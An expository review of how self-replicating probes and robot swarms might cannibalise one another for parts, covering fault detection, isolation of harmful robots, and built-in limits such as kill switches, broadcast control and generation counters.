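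A prey probe would contain little material, however. The landing payload in Robert Freitas's 1980 design was a 450-tonne factory, while Ceres is 950 km across. Dismantling a probe would save a predator work, but the rock would supply far more material, so the predator would have most reason to hunt for the parts that are hardest to make. The models do not distinguish those parts from other material. In the worked example, *β* is five times *δ*, so predators consume five prey for every predator they add, but nobody has derived that ratio from what a dismantled probe would supply.

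The stolen parts would also have to fit. Chen and colleagues assume that a predator appears when a probe no longer recognises the originals as its own kind. A fault in the recognition software could cause this without changing the hardware, so stolen motors would still fit. After many more generations, connectors and voltages might differ. The predator could then still melt its prey down for refined metal, but it could no longer reuse finished chips and bearings. Cannibalisation would therefore probably be most useful soon after the two lines separated, whereas the equations keep its value constant.

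### Could such probes exist?

All the models of unlimited growth assume full or nearly full closure. Ellery considers this achievable and describes self-replication as "imminent". His evidence includes 3D-printed electric motors, a proposed way of printing electronic circuits, and asteroids that contain metals, ceramics and ingredients for plastics. But he says only that the materials for the motors could come from space, and a factory that prints its own printer from rock would require far more than the ability to print a motor.

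Marinko doubts that anyone has worked out the process in enough detail. Earlier studies assumed that 90% to 96% of the system could be made on site, but the missing few percent are the hardest items to make, including semiconductors, sensors and wire insulation. Readers gave reasonable answers to some of Marinko's objections. Marinko points out that nearly all insulation on Earth is plastic made from oil, and readers replied that a probe could make plastics from the carbon compounds in some asteroids. They also suggested using metallic asteroids to avoid some of the smelting, and spinning the equipment to replace gravity. Chips are a harder problem, and one otherwise optimistic reader called them by far the biggest hurdle.

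Marinko is also concerned about age, because a probe might have to survive a voyage of tens of thousands of years, and the best evidence of how long spacecraft last comes from the Voyager probes, which have lasted about 50 years. This concern is weaker for faster probes. A journey of 5 light years takes 50 years at a tenth of the speed of light and 500 years at Kowald's slower speed.

If probes could make everything except their chips, predation would look different from any of these models. The near-term probe that Olivia Borgue and Andreas Hein proposed in 2021 would copy about 70% of its own mass and carry chips and solar cells from home. A first probe that left with a hundred spare sets of chips could have at most a hundred descendants, however much rock they found. Once those sets ran out, a predator could copy itself only by taking chips from a working probe or a dead one, and each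 copy built from a working probe would leave the total number of working probes unchanged.

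## Finding and isolating machines that harm the swarm

The prey probes in Chen's model cannot recognise a predator and shut it out. Engineers who build robot swarms have worked on a simpler version of this problem, which is how a group can notice a member that harms the others and limit the damage. Nearly all their work concerns accidental faults. But like the most harmful faulty robots, a robot that stripped its neighbours would stay active while the others went on treating it as a normal member.

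### A dead motor and a live radio

Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, examined the claim that large numbers make a swarm robust because many robots remain when one fails. They worked out what each kind of fault would do to a swarm that has to surround a target, as marine robots might surround an oil spill. The robots stay together by radio. Each one regularly broadcasts its own identity and those of its neighbours. If a robot loses contact with a neighbour and too few of its other neighbours can still hear the lost one, it turns back.

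Winfield and Nembrini considered six faults (in the motors, the radio, the avoidance sensors, the target sensor, the control system, or everything at once) and five things the swarm has to do. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the swarm, nine had a minor effect and six were serious. In all six, a robot stands still while its radio keeps working. Its neighbours turn back to stay in contact with it, so it anchors the swarm. A robot with a broken radio wanders off. Total failure harms the swarm least, because a completely dead robot is only an obstacle.

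They still concluded that swarms deserve their reputation for robustness. However, one formula they tried points the other way. Suppose each robot has a probability *p*₁ of dead motors and *p*₆ of total failure, and that a single robot with dead motors stops the swarm. The reliability of *N* robots is then

*R* = (1 − *p*₁)^*N* − *p*₆^*N*

The first term is the chance that no robot has dead motors, and the second is the chance that every robot is completely dead. With *p*₁ at 0.001 and *p*₆ at 0.1, the best swarm size is between three and four robots. Reliability falls to about 0.90 for 100 robots and 0.37 for 1,000. Winfield and Nembrini warned against taking this result literally, and experiments later showed that one robot with dead motors usually delays a swarm without stopping it.

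### Why more robots can make it worse

Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, ran those experiments with ten e-pucks, small wheeled research robots that had to move together towards an infrared beacon. Each robot could sense whether the beacon's light reached it or was blocked by another robot, but not the beacon's direction. It flashed infrared so that the others could sense it, steered away from robots that came too close, and turned towards the middle of the group after 2.5 seconds without having to avoid anything. Robots in the beacon's light kept slightly further from their neighbours than those in shadow, which made the whole group drift towards the beacon. The effect required at least five robots.

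Bjerknes and Winfield made one or two robots fail, either completely or only in the motors, and timed how long the rest took to get clear of them. They ran each case ten times.

| Failure | Average time to get clear (seconds) |
|---|---|
| None (time to pass a robot that causes no delay) | 328 |
| One dead robot | 387 |
| Two dead robots | 453 |
| One robot with dead motors | 879 |
| Two robots with dead motors | 1,279, in the six runs that reached the beacon |

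A robot with dead motors kept flashing, so the others were still drawn to it. With two such robots, the swarm broke down completely in four of the ten runs, and in the other six as many as three healthy robots stayed behind. Bjerknes and Winfield call the swarm's escape from a failed robot "swarm self-repair", although the robot itself stays broken.

Larger swarms take longer to get clear. A swarm's width grows with the square root of the number of robots, and its speed falls by the same factor, so the time is proportional to the number of robots. At 87.9 seconds per robot, 40 robots take almost an hour. If a robot runs for eight hours on average before it fails, between four and five will fail during that hour. Bjerknes and Winfield assume that a swarm can cope with at most 10% of its robots failing, or four in a swarm of 40, so their model gives a swarm of that size a reliability of 0.5.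 A swarm of 100 would take nearly two and a half hours, and about 26 would fail in that time.

Adding robots doesn't help because the share that fails before the swarm gets clear rises with the size of the swarm, while the share it can tolerate stays at 10%. With these figures, the two shares are equal at about 35 robots. When Bjerknes and Winfield tripled the average time a robot runs before failing to 24 hours, the largest swarm with a reliability of 0.9 grew from 20 robots to 70.

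The exact limit is uncertain because the eight-hour figure came from a study of 13 robots of other makes, and the 10% figure came from tests with ten robots. If large swarms could tolerate 20%, the limit would be about 73 robots instead of 35. The argument also applies only to tasks that depend on robots interacting. If each robot can do the job alone, the group loses little more than the stuck robot's work. Still, one counterexample refutes the general claim that swarms are robust by default. Bjerknes and Winfield concluded that large swarms would need something like an immune system.

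### Watching for a missing flash

A swarm first has to find the faulty robot. Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo (2009), in *From Fireflies to Fault-Tolerant Swarms of Robots*, borrowed a method from fireflies that flash in unison. Each robot flashes its lights periodically and adjusts its timing to match its neighbours' flashes. Once the robots are synchronised, they treat any robot that stays dark as faulty.

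Christensen reports in *Fault Detection in Autonomous Robots* that robots detected failed members of their group correctly and in good time, both in simulation and on real hardware. A group could also survive fairly high failure rates if its members repaired the failed robots they found, though the researchers only simulated the repairs.

Like the York modules' check for silent neighbours, this method would miss a robot whose motors had died but which kept flashing. Christensen therefore let robots detect their own faults and stop flashing on purpose. He recorded sensor data from real robots in three tasks, before and after he introduced a fault, and trained neural networks to recognise the difference. A single detector could learn to recognise several faults. He also trained a detector that let one robot recognise faults in another.

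Other researchers have tried to make robots better at observing their neighbours. In *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*, Millard (2016) used internal models to let a robot compare what its neighbour does with what a healthy robot should do. In *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017) also had the swarm detect faults itself, without a central controller. Methods like these could in principle catch a robot that moves and signals but behaves wrongly. A parasite would be harder to identify, because a robot unscrewing a neighbour's motor makes much the same movements whether it is repairing the neighbour or stealing the part.

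A more recent approach is to act before a fault does harm. Many faults develop gradually, and *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) proposes dealing with them while the robot still works. In almost all the cases tested, this did at least as well as waiting for a fault to appear. If it means replacing a part early, the swarm needs spares, as it does for scheduled replacement.

### Surrounding a failing robot

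*An Immune-Inspired Swarm Aggregation Algorithm for Self-Healing Swarm Robotic Systems* (Timmis, Ismail and colleagues, 2016) describes a way for a swarm to respond to a faulty robot. The method is based on the granuloma, a wall of immune cells that forms around infected cells and keeps the infection from spreading. It is for robots whose batteries are too low to drive the motors but can still power a light. In a test with four real e-puck robots, the lights lasted 26 to 30 minutes after the wheels had stopped, which would leave time for a rescue.

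The rest of the work was simulated. Ten robots started with 5,000 joules each and headed for a beacon. After 100 seconds, between one and five of them dropped to 500 joules and stopped. Timmis and colleagues ran each case ten times, first without repair and then with three rules for sharing energy.

Under the simplest rule, the healthy robot nearest a failed one had to give it energy. This is like taking a part from the nearest working machine, and it failed in a similar way, because some donors gave so much energy that they stopped too. The second rule split the donation among three robots, favouring those with more energy. Donors lost less, but robots crowded around the failed ones and got in each other's way. Timmis and colleagues describe the second rule as better than the first when three or more robots fail, but they found no significant difference in their statistical tests. With either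 rule, as with no repair, the swarm reached the beacon after one or two failures but not after three or more.

The granuloma rule adjusts the number of donors to the need:

1. The failing robot broadcasts its position and the energy it needs to robots within a set distance.
2. Healthy robots reply with their own positions and energy levels, and the failing robot keeps asking until the offers cover its need.
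3. Only the robots required gather around it and share their energy.
4. The donors and the failing robot show a green light, which tells the others to treat them as an obstacle and carry on.

With this rule, the swarm reached the beacon even when five of the ten robots failed, and the average energy stayed above the minimum needed to move. The swarm had enough energy under the simpler rules too, since five robots with 5,000 joules and five with 500 average 2,750, before subtracting what they use on the way. Those rules failed because they put the energy in the wrong places or blocked the path to it.

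The result doesn't apply directly to parts, because a donor can keep driving after giving away a third of its energy but can't give away a third of a motor. The experiment also didn't test detection, since the failing robots signalled their own failures. Recharging would not fix a jammed wheel, although the green light might still keep other robots from gathering around the stuck robot.

Timmis and colleagues left tests on real robots for later. Such tests matter more for swarms than for many other machines. Winfield explained in The Engineer's *Hive hopes* that small differences between real robots affect how a swarm organises itself in ways nobody fully understands, and that behaviour seen in simulation often fails to appear in hardware.

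### Making false reports expensive

A robot can also harm a swarm by giving it false information. Computer scientists call such a robot "Byzantine", whether it is malicious or broken. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo note in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (2023) that a single Byzantine robot can disrupt the coordination of a whole swarm.

In the experiments, robots had to estimate what fraction of a floor's tiles were white. Each robot sent its estimate to a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. The blockchain was a shared record that every robot kept a copy of and updated when it met other robots. According to the news site Rocking Robots, the system rewarded robots with tokens for useful information and penalised Byzantine robots, which kept the Byzantine robots from taking part in the swarm's activities and influencing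 the result. Running the blockchain takes extra memory and computing power but has little effect on the robots' performance.

The tests used real and simulated robots. In their summary on the website Robohub, *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (2023), the researchers report that the swarm neutralised harmful robots without human help. Of the defences described here, this comes closest to a tested way of excluding a dishonest member.

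The contract has no direct measurement of the floor, so it presumably has to check each estimate against the others. Any such system depends on most of the reports being sound. If most robots had the same sensor fault, the accurate robots would look like outliers and lose their tokens.

Tokens could be especially useful in open swarms, where owners with competing interests add their own robots. *A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots* (Van Calck, Pacheco and colleagues, 2023) proposes a market for such swarms in which robots buy and sell information. The same kind of record could list every transfer of parts, making it easy to spot a robot that kept taking them from working machines. Both this use and any benefit against theft are inferences. A robot with no tokens could still unscrew a neighbour's motor unless the neighbour's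 hardware prevented its removal.

### When most of the accused are healthy

When faults are rare, even a good detector will mostly flag healthy robots. Suppose that 10 robots in a swarm of 1,000 are faulty, and that a check catches 95% of faulty robots but also flags 5% of healthy ones. On average, it will flag 9.5 faulty robots and 49.5 of the 990 healthy ones, so about 84% of the flagged robots will be healthy.

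If the swarm treated all 59 as donors, it would dismantle about five working robots for every faulty one. Yet one donor could be enough if each faulty robot lacked a different part, as in the ten-machine example. Repeating the check would make the damage much worse. If the false alarms were independent and the swarm checked every robot daily, it would flag more than half the healthy robots at least once within 14 days.

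Only a few of the donors were actually faulty, but those could pass their bad parts on to other machines. A robot flagged by an alarm therefore also needs a diagnosis before other machines strip it for parts.

A second check before acting helps a great deal, provided it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. The table shows the average results for the same swarm.

| Procedure | Faulty robots flagged | Healthy robots flagged | Healthy share of those flagged |
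|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% |
| Second, independent check of flagged robots | 9.0 | 2.5 | 22% |
| Second check, but half the false alarms always recur | 9.0 | 26.0 | 74% |
| Three independent checks of every robot, majority decides | 9.9 | 7.2 | 42% |

A false alarm with a lasting cause would recur. For example, a healthy robot with a dim light would fail the firefly test every time, however many neighbours checked it. A different kind of test, such as having the robot drive a metre and turn around, would be much more informative than checking its light again.

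While it waits for that test, the robot could go into quarantine. It would stop working with other robots or repairing them, but would keep all its parts. If the swarm checked its robots once a day and the second test took an hour, false alarms would take up about 50 of nearly 24,000 robot-hours a day. The main advantage is that the swarm can undo quarantine at once, unlike dismantling. As with repairs, the swarm would need to limit how many robots were out of service at a time.

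The granuloma simulation comes closest to testing this idea, but the robots it isolated really were failing. Quarantining robots that may be healthy and dismantling them only after a second test are inferences from the arithmetic, as are the rules below about accusations.

### A robot that gains from accusing others

If flagged robots become donors and the accuser gets the parts, a false accusation is an easy way to steal. Suppose the swarm accepts a false accusation with probability *a*, which gives the accuser a part worth 1, and otherwise fines the accuser *f*. Accusing a healthy neighbour then pays on average unless

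*f* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

The fine must be worth more than one part if the swarm accepts half of all false accusations, and more than nine parts if it accepts 90%.

Fines also punish honest mistakes. If a robot reported every alarm from the detector in the example, 84% of its reports would be wrong. A fine heavy enough to deter false accusers could therefore stop honest robots from reporting anything until their detectors improved.

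It would be simpler to remove the reward for false accusations by always giving salvaged parts to the machine where they would do the most good. An accuser would then usually gain nothing from a neighbour's removal. A vote among several neighbours would also help, though not if most of them wanted parts from the same robot. The token economy that discourages false estimates might also discourage false accusations, but Strobel's robots reported on floor tiles, not on one another.

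Both Christensen's method and the granuloma algorithm rely to some extent on robots reporting their own faults, so the penalty for being faulty matters too. In the granuloma simulation, a robot that reported a low battery got energy. If a report led to dismantling instead, a robot programmed to maximise its own running time would run for longer if it kept flashing and hid the fault. Quarantine followed by an attempt at repair would reduce the advantage of hiding it.

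## Limits built into self-replicating machines

A swarm can quarantine a harmful machine only after it has started to misbehave. Designers of self-replicating machines have mostly tried to act earlier, with limits on growth and evolution that every machine would carry from the start. No working replicator exists to test these limits on, so the evidence for them comes from calculations and comparisons with living cells, computers and spacecraft. The designers were also concerned with runaway growth, not theft of parts. The claims below about cannibalisation are therefore inferences from how each safeguard works, unless attributed to a named source.

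### The Foresight Guidelines

The main attempt to turn such limits into rules is the Foresight Guidelines, which grew out of a February 1999 workshop in Monterey, California. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) announced the first public version. The guidelines cover machines that build things molecule by molecule, but most of the design rules would suit larger robots equally well.

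Freitas and Merkle helped draft the guidelines and list their main rules. Artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. They should leave audit trails, and designers should encrypt any blueprint a replicator carries so that a copying error scrambles it. Designers should build in safety mechanisms, such as a termination date, a need for broadcast instructions, or a need for a fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature.

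These rules are voluntary. The first company to support them, Zyvex, employed both Freitas and Merkle. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill calling for a study of safety standards for self-replicating nanoscale machines, but the final law asked only for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, writes that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation made acceptance difficult. He also concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls. Dyson thought the guidelines might be "a bit too cautious".

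Freitas and Merkle believe that designers can make the risk of malfunction as low as they like by adding more safeguards. If five safeguards each fail in one case out of a hundred, and the failures are independent, all five fail together only once in ten billion cases. But if all five run on the same controller, its failure could disable them all. The closest thing to a field test of a built-in limit is "terminator" technology, which plant breeders developed to keep genetically modified crops from spreading their genes to nearby fields. Freitas and Merkle report that it had only limited success.

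### Withheld materials

*To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (Ellery and Eiben, 2019) proposes more specific safeguards for a self-replicating machine that would build infrastructure on the Moon from local materials. There are six layers of protection, inspired by the Royal Navy's layered air defences. Two of them are kill switches that withhold materials.

The first switch is salt, which Earth would ship in because sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon. Without it, the machines could not make silicone plastics, strong magnets for their motors, or the chemicals they need to extract metals. The other switch is tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium, which the machines would get from asteroid material at a central site near the lunar south pole. Without these, they could not make tool steel or the vacuum tubes in their computers.

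Both switches depend on local conditions. Ellery and Eiben note that the salt switch would not work on Mars, and that central supply sites would become bottlenecks as the population grew. Neither switch could control a probe at another star.

Machines already in operation would keep working for a time after their salt supply was cut off. In the chemistry that Ellery and Eiben outline, sodium and chlorine serve mainly as reagents, and several reactions return them for reuse. If a machine lost 5% of its salt in each production cycle, it would still have about half after 13 cycles. A machine with enough salt for two offspring could also build both after deliveries stopped.

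Once the reserves ran out, the machines could get more only from each other, like probes that had used up the chips they brought from home. Tungsten would be especially worth taking, because it makes up 9% to 18% of the tool steel and remains in it. If dismantling a machine recovered 90% of its tungsten, ten machines would yield enough for nine new ones, so the number of machines would fall with every round of dismantling.

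The kill switch therefore limits the population even if the machines steal. But it cuts off every machine, including those that have done no harm. Machines that raid their neighbours would last longest, and if machines also passed on small differences to their copies, selection would favour raiders. A central supplier could avoid this by refusing only the offenders, but it would first have to identify them.

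Ellery and Eiben expect machines to take material from other machines, but only dead ones. They point out that an evolving population would waste resources unless it efficiently scavenged the "littered carcasses" of failed designs. A machine that can dismantle a dead neighbour can probably dismantle a live one too, so the machines would need a reliable way to tell dead neighbours from live ones.

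A vitamin works like the salt, but it is an artificial substance or part, so the limit does not depend on what happens to be rare nearby. A vitamin is better at preventing lasting parasitism if machines use it up. Suppose the vitamin is a fuel and 100 machines each have enough for ten days. Together they can run for 1,000 machine-days, however often they steal from each other, and then they all stop. If the vitamin is a computer chip that lasts for 20 years, thieves could go on stripping their neighbours for decades after the last delivery. However, a late delivery of fuel would also stop every useful machine.

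### Instructions from outside

Von Neumann's machine carries its own plans, whereas in the broadcast architecture a central computer keeps the plans and sends instructions to many simple constructors, which carry out each instruction as it arrives. Freitas and Merkle quote Merkle calling these constructors "gutless wonders", barely able to follow an order such as moving an arm one nanometre to the left. They compare the arrangement to a cell, in which DNA in the nucleus sends out messages and up to ten million ribosomes build proteins from them.

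Constructors that depend on a broadcast can still multiply quickly. Hall estimated in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems* that a microscopic robot arm would need about 100 billion steps to build a copy of itself. At a million steps a second, that takes about 28 hours, so the population could double in that time for as long as the broadcast lasted. When the broadcast stopped, any copies still being built would be left incomplete.

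The safeguard fails if a constructor can record the instructions it receives. At one byte per instruction, Hall's 100 billion steps would fill 100 gigabytes, which is far too much for a microscopic arm to store but easy for a robot the size of a car. Sitaker notes in *Approaches to limiting self-replication* (2016) that even a cheap single-board computer had a gigabyte of memory. Someone who took over the transmitter would also control every constructor at once.

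A machine might not need the plans to make a copy. Freitas and Merkle describe a design in which an analyser moves over the original machine, identifies each component and its position, and sends back this information so that the machine can build a duplicate. Withholding or encrypting the plans would not stop a machine that could copy its neighbour by examining it.

Whether stopping the signal would end cannibalisation depends on what the machines need it for. If they need it only to build copies, they would go on running, wearing out and stripping each other without it. Freitas and Merkle report a stricter rule from the televised robot contest BattleBots, where a robot must cut all power to its motion and weapons within one second of losing its remote-control signal. A similar rule in a swarm would end all stripping within a second of the signal stopping, but it would also stop a robot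 that lost the signal by driving behind a hill. While the signal lasts, the central computer could choose which machines to strip for the whole group, if it had accurate records of which parts still worked.

Sitaker suggests making replication depend on a person instead of a signal. Someone might have to carry each bucket of finished parts from the robot that makes them to the robot that assembles them, and replication would stop when that person stopped. Robots could avoid this limit by taking parts from a neighbour, although the group would lose a machine for each one built this way. Sitaker also proposes two types of robot that can each build only the other type. A robot that stripped the other type for parts would destroy the only machines able to build its own type. As with the agents in Bakker's supply chain, that would restrain a robot only if it could learn or anticipate the consequences.

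### Copying without errors

If the blueprint never changed, parasites could not evolve from mutated instructions. The simplest protection is to store several copies and take a majority vote on each symbol. Suppose each of three copies has a chance *p* of holding the wrong symbol at a given position. The vote goes wrong only if at least two copies are wrong, which has a probability of at most

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

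When *p* is 0.001, this is about 0.000003. With five copies, the number Ellery and Eiben suggest, it is about one in 100 million.

The machines have to take a majority vote among their three copies every time they copy. If they passed on the three copies separately for 100 generations and voted only at the end, about 2.5% of the symbols could be wrong. Voting in every generation and writing three fresh copies of the result would reduce this to about 0.03%.

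Error-correcting codes do the same job with less memory. They add check bits, calculated from the data, that show which bit has changed. A Hamming code, for example, adds three check bits to every four bits of data and can correct any single error among the seven, whereas storing three copies of the data would take 12 bits. Designers can also apply one code on top of another, as spacecraft engineers do, to lower the error rate to almost any level they want.

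A large population needs a very low rate of copying errors. Ellery and Eiben write that space systems routinely achieve one error in a billion bits. If machines copied a million-bit blueprint a million times, that rate would still produce about 1,000 errors. At the rate Ellery and Eiben consider desirable, one in 10¹⁵, the chance of even one error would be about 0.1%. They accept that this slows evolution but may not end it, because errors will eventually appear if the population keeps growing.

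A checksum, a number calculated from the whole blueprint, can catch the errors that remain. If it doesn't match, construction stops. Freitas and Merkle add that the faulty machine could mark itself for disposal or destroy itself. The check works only while the equipment that performs it is sound, so it would be safer for both parent and offspring to run it.

Encrypting a machine's blueprint can make a slightly altered copy useless. With a suitable cipher, one wrong bit in the encrypted text turns a whole block of the decrypted blueprint into nonsense. But some ciphers work bit by bit, so one wrong bit in the encrypted text changes only one bit of the blueprint, which is the kind of small mutation encryption is meant to prevent here. Encryption also does not protect against errors that occur after decryption.

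Dyson was most interested in encryption as a defence against hijacking, and wondered whether cells had evolved a similar defence against viruses. A machine that accepted only tapes encrypted with its own key would not build from a foreign tape, as von Neumann's machine would.

None of these methods protects the tools. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, imagines a faulty lever arm that still works but causes the same fault in every arm it helps to make. The fault would spread even if every blueprint were perfect. He compares the arm to a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold.

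Cannibalisation could also mix blueprints without any copying errors. If a machine replaces its broken memory with a neighbour's, it acquires the neighbour's blueprints, which will pass every check. Freitas and Merkle advise against letting different kinds of replicator exchange such information. Following this advice would require a swarm to treat salvaged memory differently from salvaged motors, for example by erasing each memory module and loading a clean copy of the blueprints.

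### Designs that break when they change

Designers can also accept that errors will happen and choose a design in which every error is fatal. Von Neumann preferred a tape that listed the steps of construction because he wanted machines that could evolve. Freitas and Merkle conclude that a tape describing the finished parts instead would make evolution harder. They also quote Drexler's view that a self-replicating system of tiny machines would not automatically be able to evolve, and that making it evolve would be a separate and difficult task.

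Tierra's 45-instruction parasite suggests a gap in this approach, because a test of each program alone would have found it unable to replicate. To learn whether a mutation is fatal, designers would therefore have to test the altered machine among healthy neighbours, including some it could strip for parts.

### Counting generations

A population could also count its generations and stop at a fixed number. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) bases such a counter on telomeres, stretches of repeated DNA that protect the ends of chromosomes. In most human cells, telomeres shorten with every division, and after about 50 divisions the cell can no longer divide. The enzyme telomerase can lengthen them again. It is switched off in most healthy body cells but active in 85% to 90% of human tumours, which lets them keep growing.

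In Ellery's design, each machine's memory has a tail of blank cells, one for every generation still allowed. Before copying itself, the machine physically removes one cell from its tail. It then builds offspring with tails of the same reduced length. A machine with no tail left cannot copy itself. Ellery prefers removing a cell to changing a number in software because the removal is harder to undo.

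With 13 cells and two offspring per generation, the population triples 13 times and reaches about 1.6 million. The total depends heavily on the number of offspring, as the table shows. The last row uses a rule that Freitas and Merkle describe, under which each machine has offspring only once.

| Offspring allowed | Machines after 13 generations |
|---|---|
| One in every generation | 8,192 |
| Two in every generation | 1,594,323 |
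| Three in every generation | 67,108,864 |
| Two in a machine's lifetime | 16,383 |

The tail limits the number of generations but not the number of offspring in each. Ellery considers it reliable if every machine makes one copy per generation. To allow two, he needs a second counter, such as a toggle switch, and if this fails, the machine might keep making copies without using up more of its tail. He likens the result to cancer, though the comparison is slightly loose because telomerase restores the tail in cancer, whereas a broken switch removes the limit on offspring without changing the tail.

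The harm would depend on when the switch broke. If it broke in the first machine's first generation, each extra offspring would have 12 cells left and could found a family of 531,441. If it broke in the last generation, the extra offspring would have no tail and could not reproduce.

A real reset would be worse, because a machine with all 13 cells restored could found another population of 1.6 million. A machine that builds tails for its offspring has the equipment to build longer ones, and only its instructions prevent it, so the counter is no safer than the blueprint. Ellery and Eiben had already suggested storing several copies of critical functions such as a generation limit.

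Ellery mentions that 10% to 15% of cancers maintain their telomeres without telomerase, by copying DNA from one telomere to another, but he does not pursue the engineering parallel. The nearest equivalent would be for a machine with no memory cells left to take the tail of memory cells from a neighbour that had eight. It could then have a family of up to 6,561 machines, including itself. The limit for the whole population would not rise, because the neighbour would lose the same allowance, but the first machine's descendants would replace the neighbour's.

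A birth counter also has no effect on repair. A machine at the end of its tail could replace its motors, frame and sensors one at a time with parts from its neighbours. Because these repairs are not births, they could continue for as long as the neighbours had parts. Even if every counter worked perfectly, the population would eventually be unable to replace its losses. It would then depend on a closed stock of parts, and each motor that wore out would make the remaining ones more valuable.

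As a last resort, Ellery proposes a computer virus that would activate if a machine started building a third offspring in one generation. The virus would change the settings of the machine's neural networks so that they could do little except output those same settings. Ellery considered setting all the connections to zero, but worried that fine metal whiskers might grow across the gaps and reconnect the circuits. Because the virus would leave the body intact, a group short of parts could use those of the disabled machine. However, a false alarm would disable a healthy machine.

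### Dates, fixed weights and silence

A termination date limits how long a machine runs rather than how often it copies itself. It would stop a machine that takes parts from others as surely as any other machine, provided its clock worked. If 1,000 machines were due to stop on the same day and one clock failed, the machine still running could strip the other 999 for working parts. Staggered dates would avoid this sudden surplus, but any machine that ran past its date would then have running neighbours to strip. The date would also have to apply to the whole machine, because if it were stored only in the controller, a machine could run longer by taking a younger neighbour's controller.

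Ellery and Eiben would also prevent the machines from learning. Designers would train the neural networks beforehand, and the machines would print them as electrical circuits with fixed weights (the strengths of the connections between artificial neurons). A two-neuron circuit of this kind has steered a small desktop robot around obstacles. But no two printed circuits are exactly alike, so each needs some adjustment after manufacture. Ellery and Eiben admit that this conflicts with a ban on changing the weights.

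A machine with fixed weights could not learn from experience that stealing is beneficial. It also could not learn to help, as Bakker's agents did, or to avoid a neighbour that steals. But a rule such as "take the nearest working motor" requires no learning, and fixed weights would preserve it like any other rule.

The remaining safeguard is to let the machines receive messages but not send any to each other. This would stop them from pooling their computing power and keep a faulty control program from spreading through the swarm by radio. However, a machine still has to pass its instructions to its offspring, so a faulty program could still spread that way.

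Preventing the machines from communicating would damage cooperative repair more than any of the other safeguards. A machine with a broken motor could not signal for help, and a group could not compare machines to find the best donor. Robots could not flash to show that they were healthy or warn others about a thief. Nearly all the methods for isolating a harmful robot depend on such messages. A central supervisor could take over some of this work, but only if the machines could still report to it.

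### Parts that work in only one machine

A lock on each part would prevent theft more directly. If a motor ran only after exchanging a secret code with its own controller, a thief would gain nothing by taking it. The Foresight Guidelines similarly recommend routing control signals through the whole device so that its subassemblies do not work independently. This is meant to control replication, but it would also make a stolen subassembly of little use to the thief.

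The same lock would also prevent legitimate repairs, leaving the group in the ten-machine example with five working machines instead of nine. Robots like Hex-DMR II are repairable because any module of the right type works in any of them.

A better lock would open only with permission. A machine going out of service could release its own parts, as a dying Truss Link detaches from its neighbours. A machine that failed suddenly could not, so another machine or a supervisor would need a key. If a supervisor held all the keys, repairs would have to wait for it. If a majority of nearby machines could release a part, they could also agree to strip a healthy neighbour. No lock would stop a machine that needed the motor only for its metal.

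### The case for allowing evolution

Most of these safeguards are meant to prevent evolution, but Eiben wants to use it. His EvoSphere is a plan for robots that evolve in the real world. Ellery and Eiben describe a "birth clinic" that builds each robot from raw materials, a "nursery" where it learns to control its body, and an arena that tests whether it does its job. Only successful robots may reproduce. The designs can mix and change freely, but a single production centre builds all the bodies, so its human operators can refuse an unwanted design or stop all reproduction.

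This would be a strong control on births, but the robots already in the arena would keep running, and nothing in the description suggests that the centre would control what they did to each other. A robot that had learned to take parts from its neighbours could keep doing so after the centre closed, when no replacements would be arriving.

Ellery and Eiben rejected fully centralised production for their lunar machines because it rules out the exponential growth that makes self-replication attractive. They also considered steering evolution towards useful results. In unpublished work, Ellery and a colleague had used software to evolve a planetary rover's chassis design by rewarding its pulling power. But Ellery and Eiben doubted that evolution could ever be fully steered, and argued that partial control is more dangerous than none because it creates an "illusion of control".

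That argument also counts against their own six layers, which are all partial controls, but it is a useful warning against relying on only one. The hosts in Tierra and Stringmol evolved defences against parasites, which a population could not do under a ban on evolution. If a parasitic machine arrived from another maker, the population would depend on its designers to notice the problem and send a new design.

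### Is self-replication the right thing to limit?

All the limits on copying are based on the assumption that a machine is dangerous because it can self-replicate. The Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* disputes this by comparing two imaginary desktop factories. One makes tiny standard blocks from simple chemicals such as acetylene and assembles the blocks into products. The other only assembles blocks that its owner buys ready-made.

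The simpler factory could probably copy itself, because a machine that only puts blocks together might itself be made of blocks. The more advanced factory could not, since copying all its chemical equipment would take perhaps 100 times as much machinery. Yet it can make everything the simpler one can, including the simpler factory. A government trying to acquire the technology would learn far more from the advanced factory. The post concludes that self-replication is "essentially worthless" as a measure of risk from accidents or abuse.

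The example is convincing for abuse, but for accidents it shows only that replication is harmless while the machine depends on supplies it cannot get for itself. If a self-replicator could get everything it needs from sunlight and rock, its ability to copy itself would be central to the danger.

Cannibalisation depends mostly on whether a machine can use what its neighbours are made of. A repair robot that never copies itself can still strip a working neighbour if their motors are interchangeable. The simpler factory depends on bought blocks, but if it could also take finished products apart, it could get blocks from any product made of them, including the other factories.
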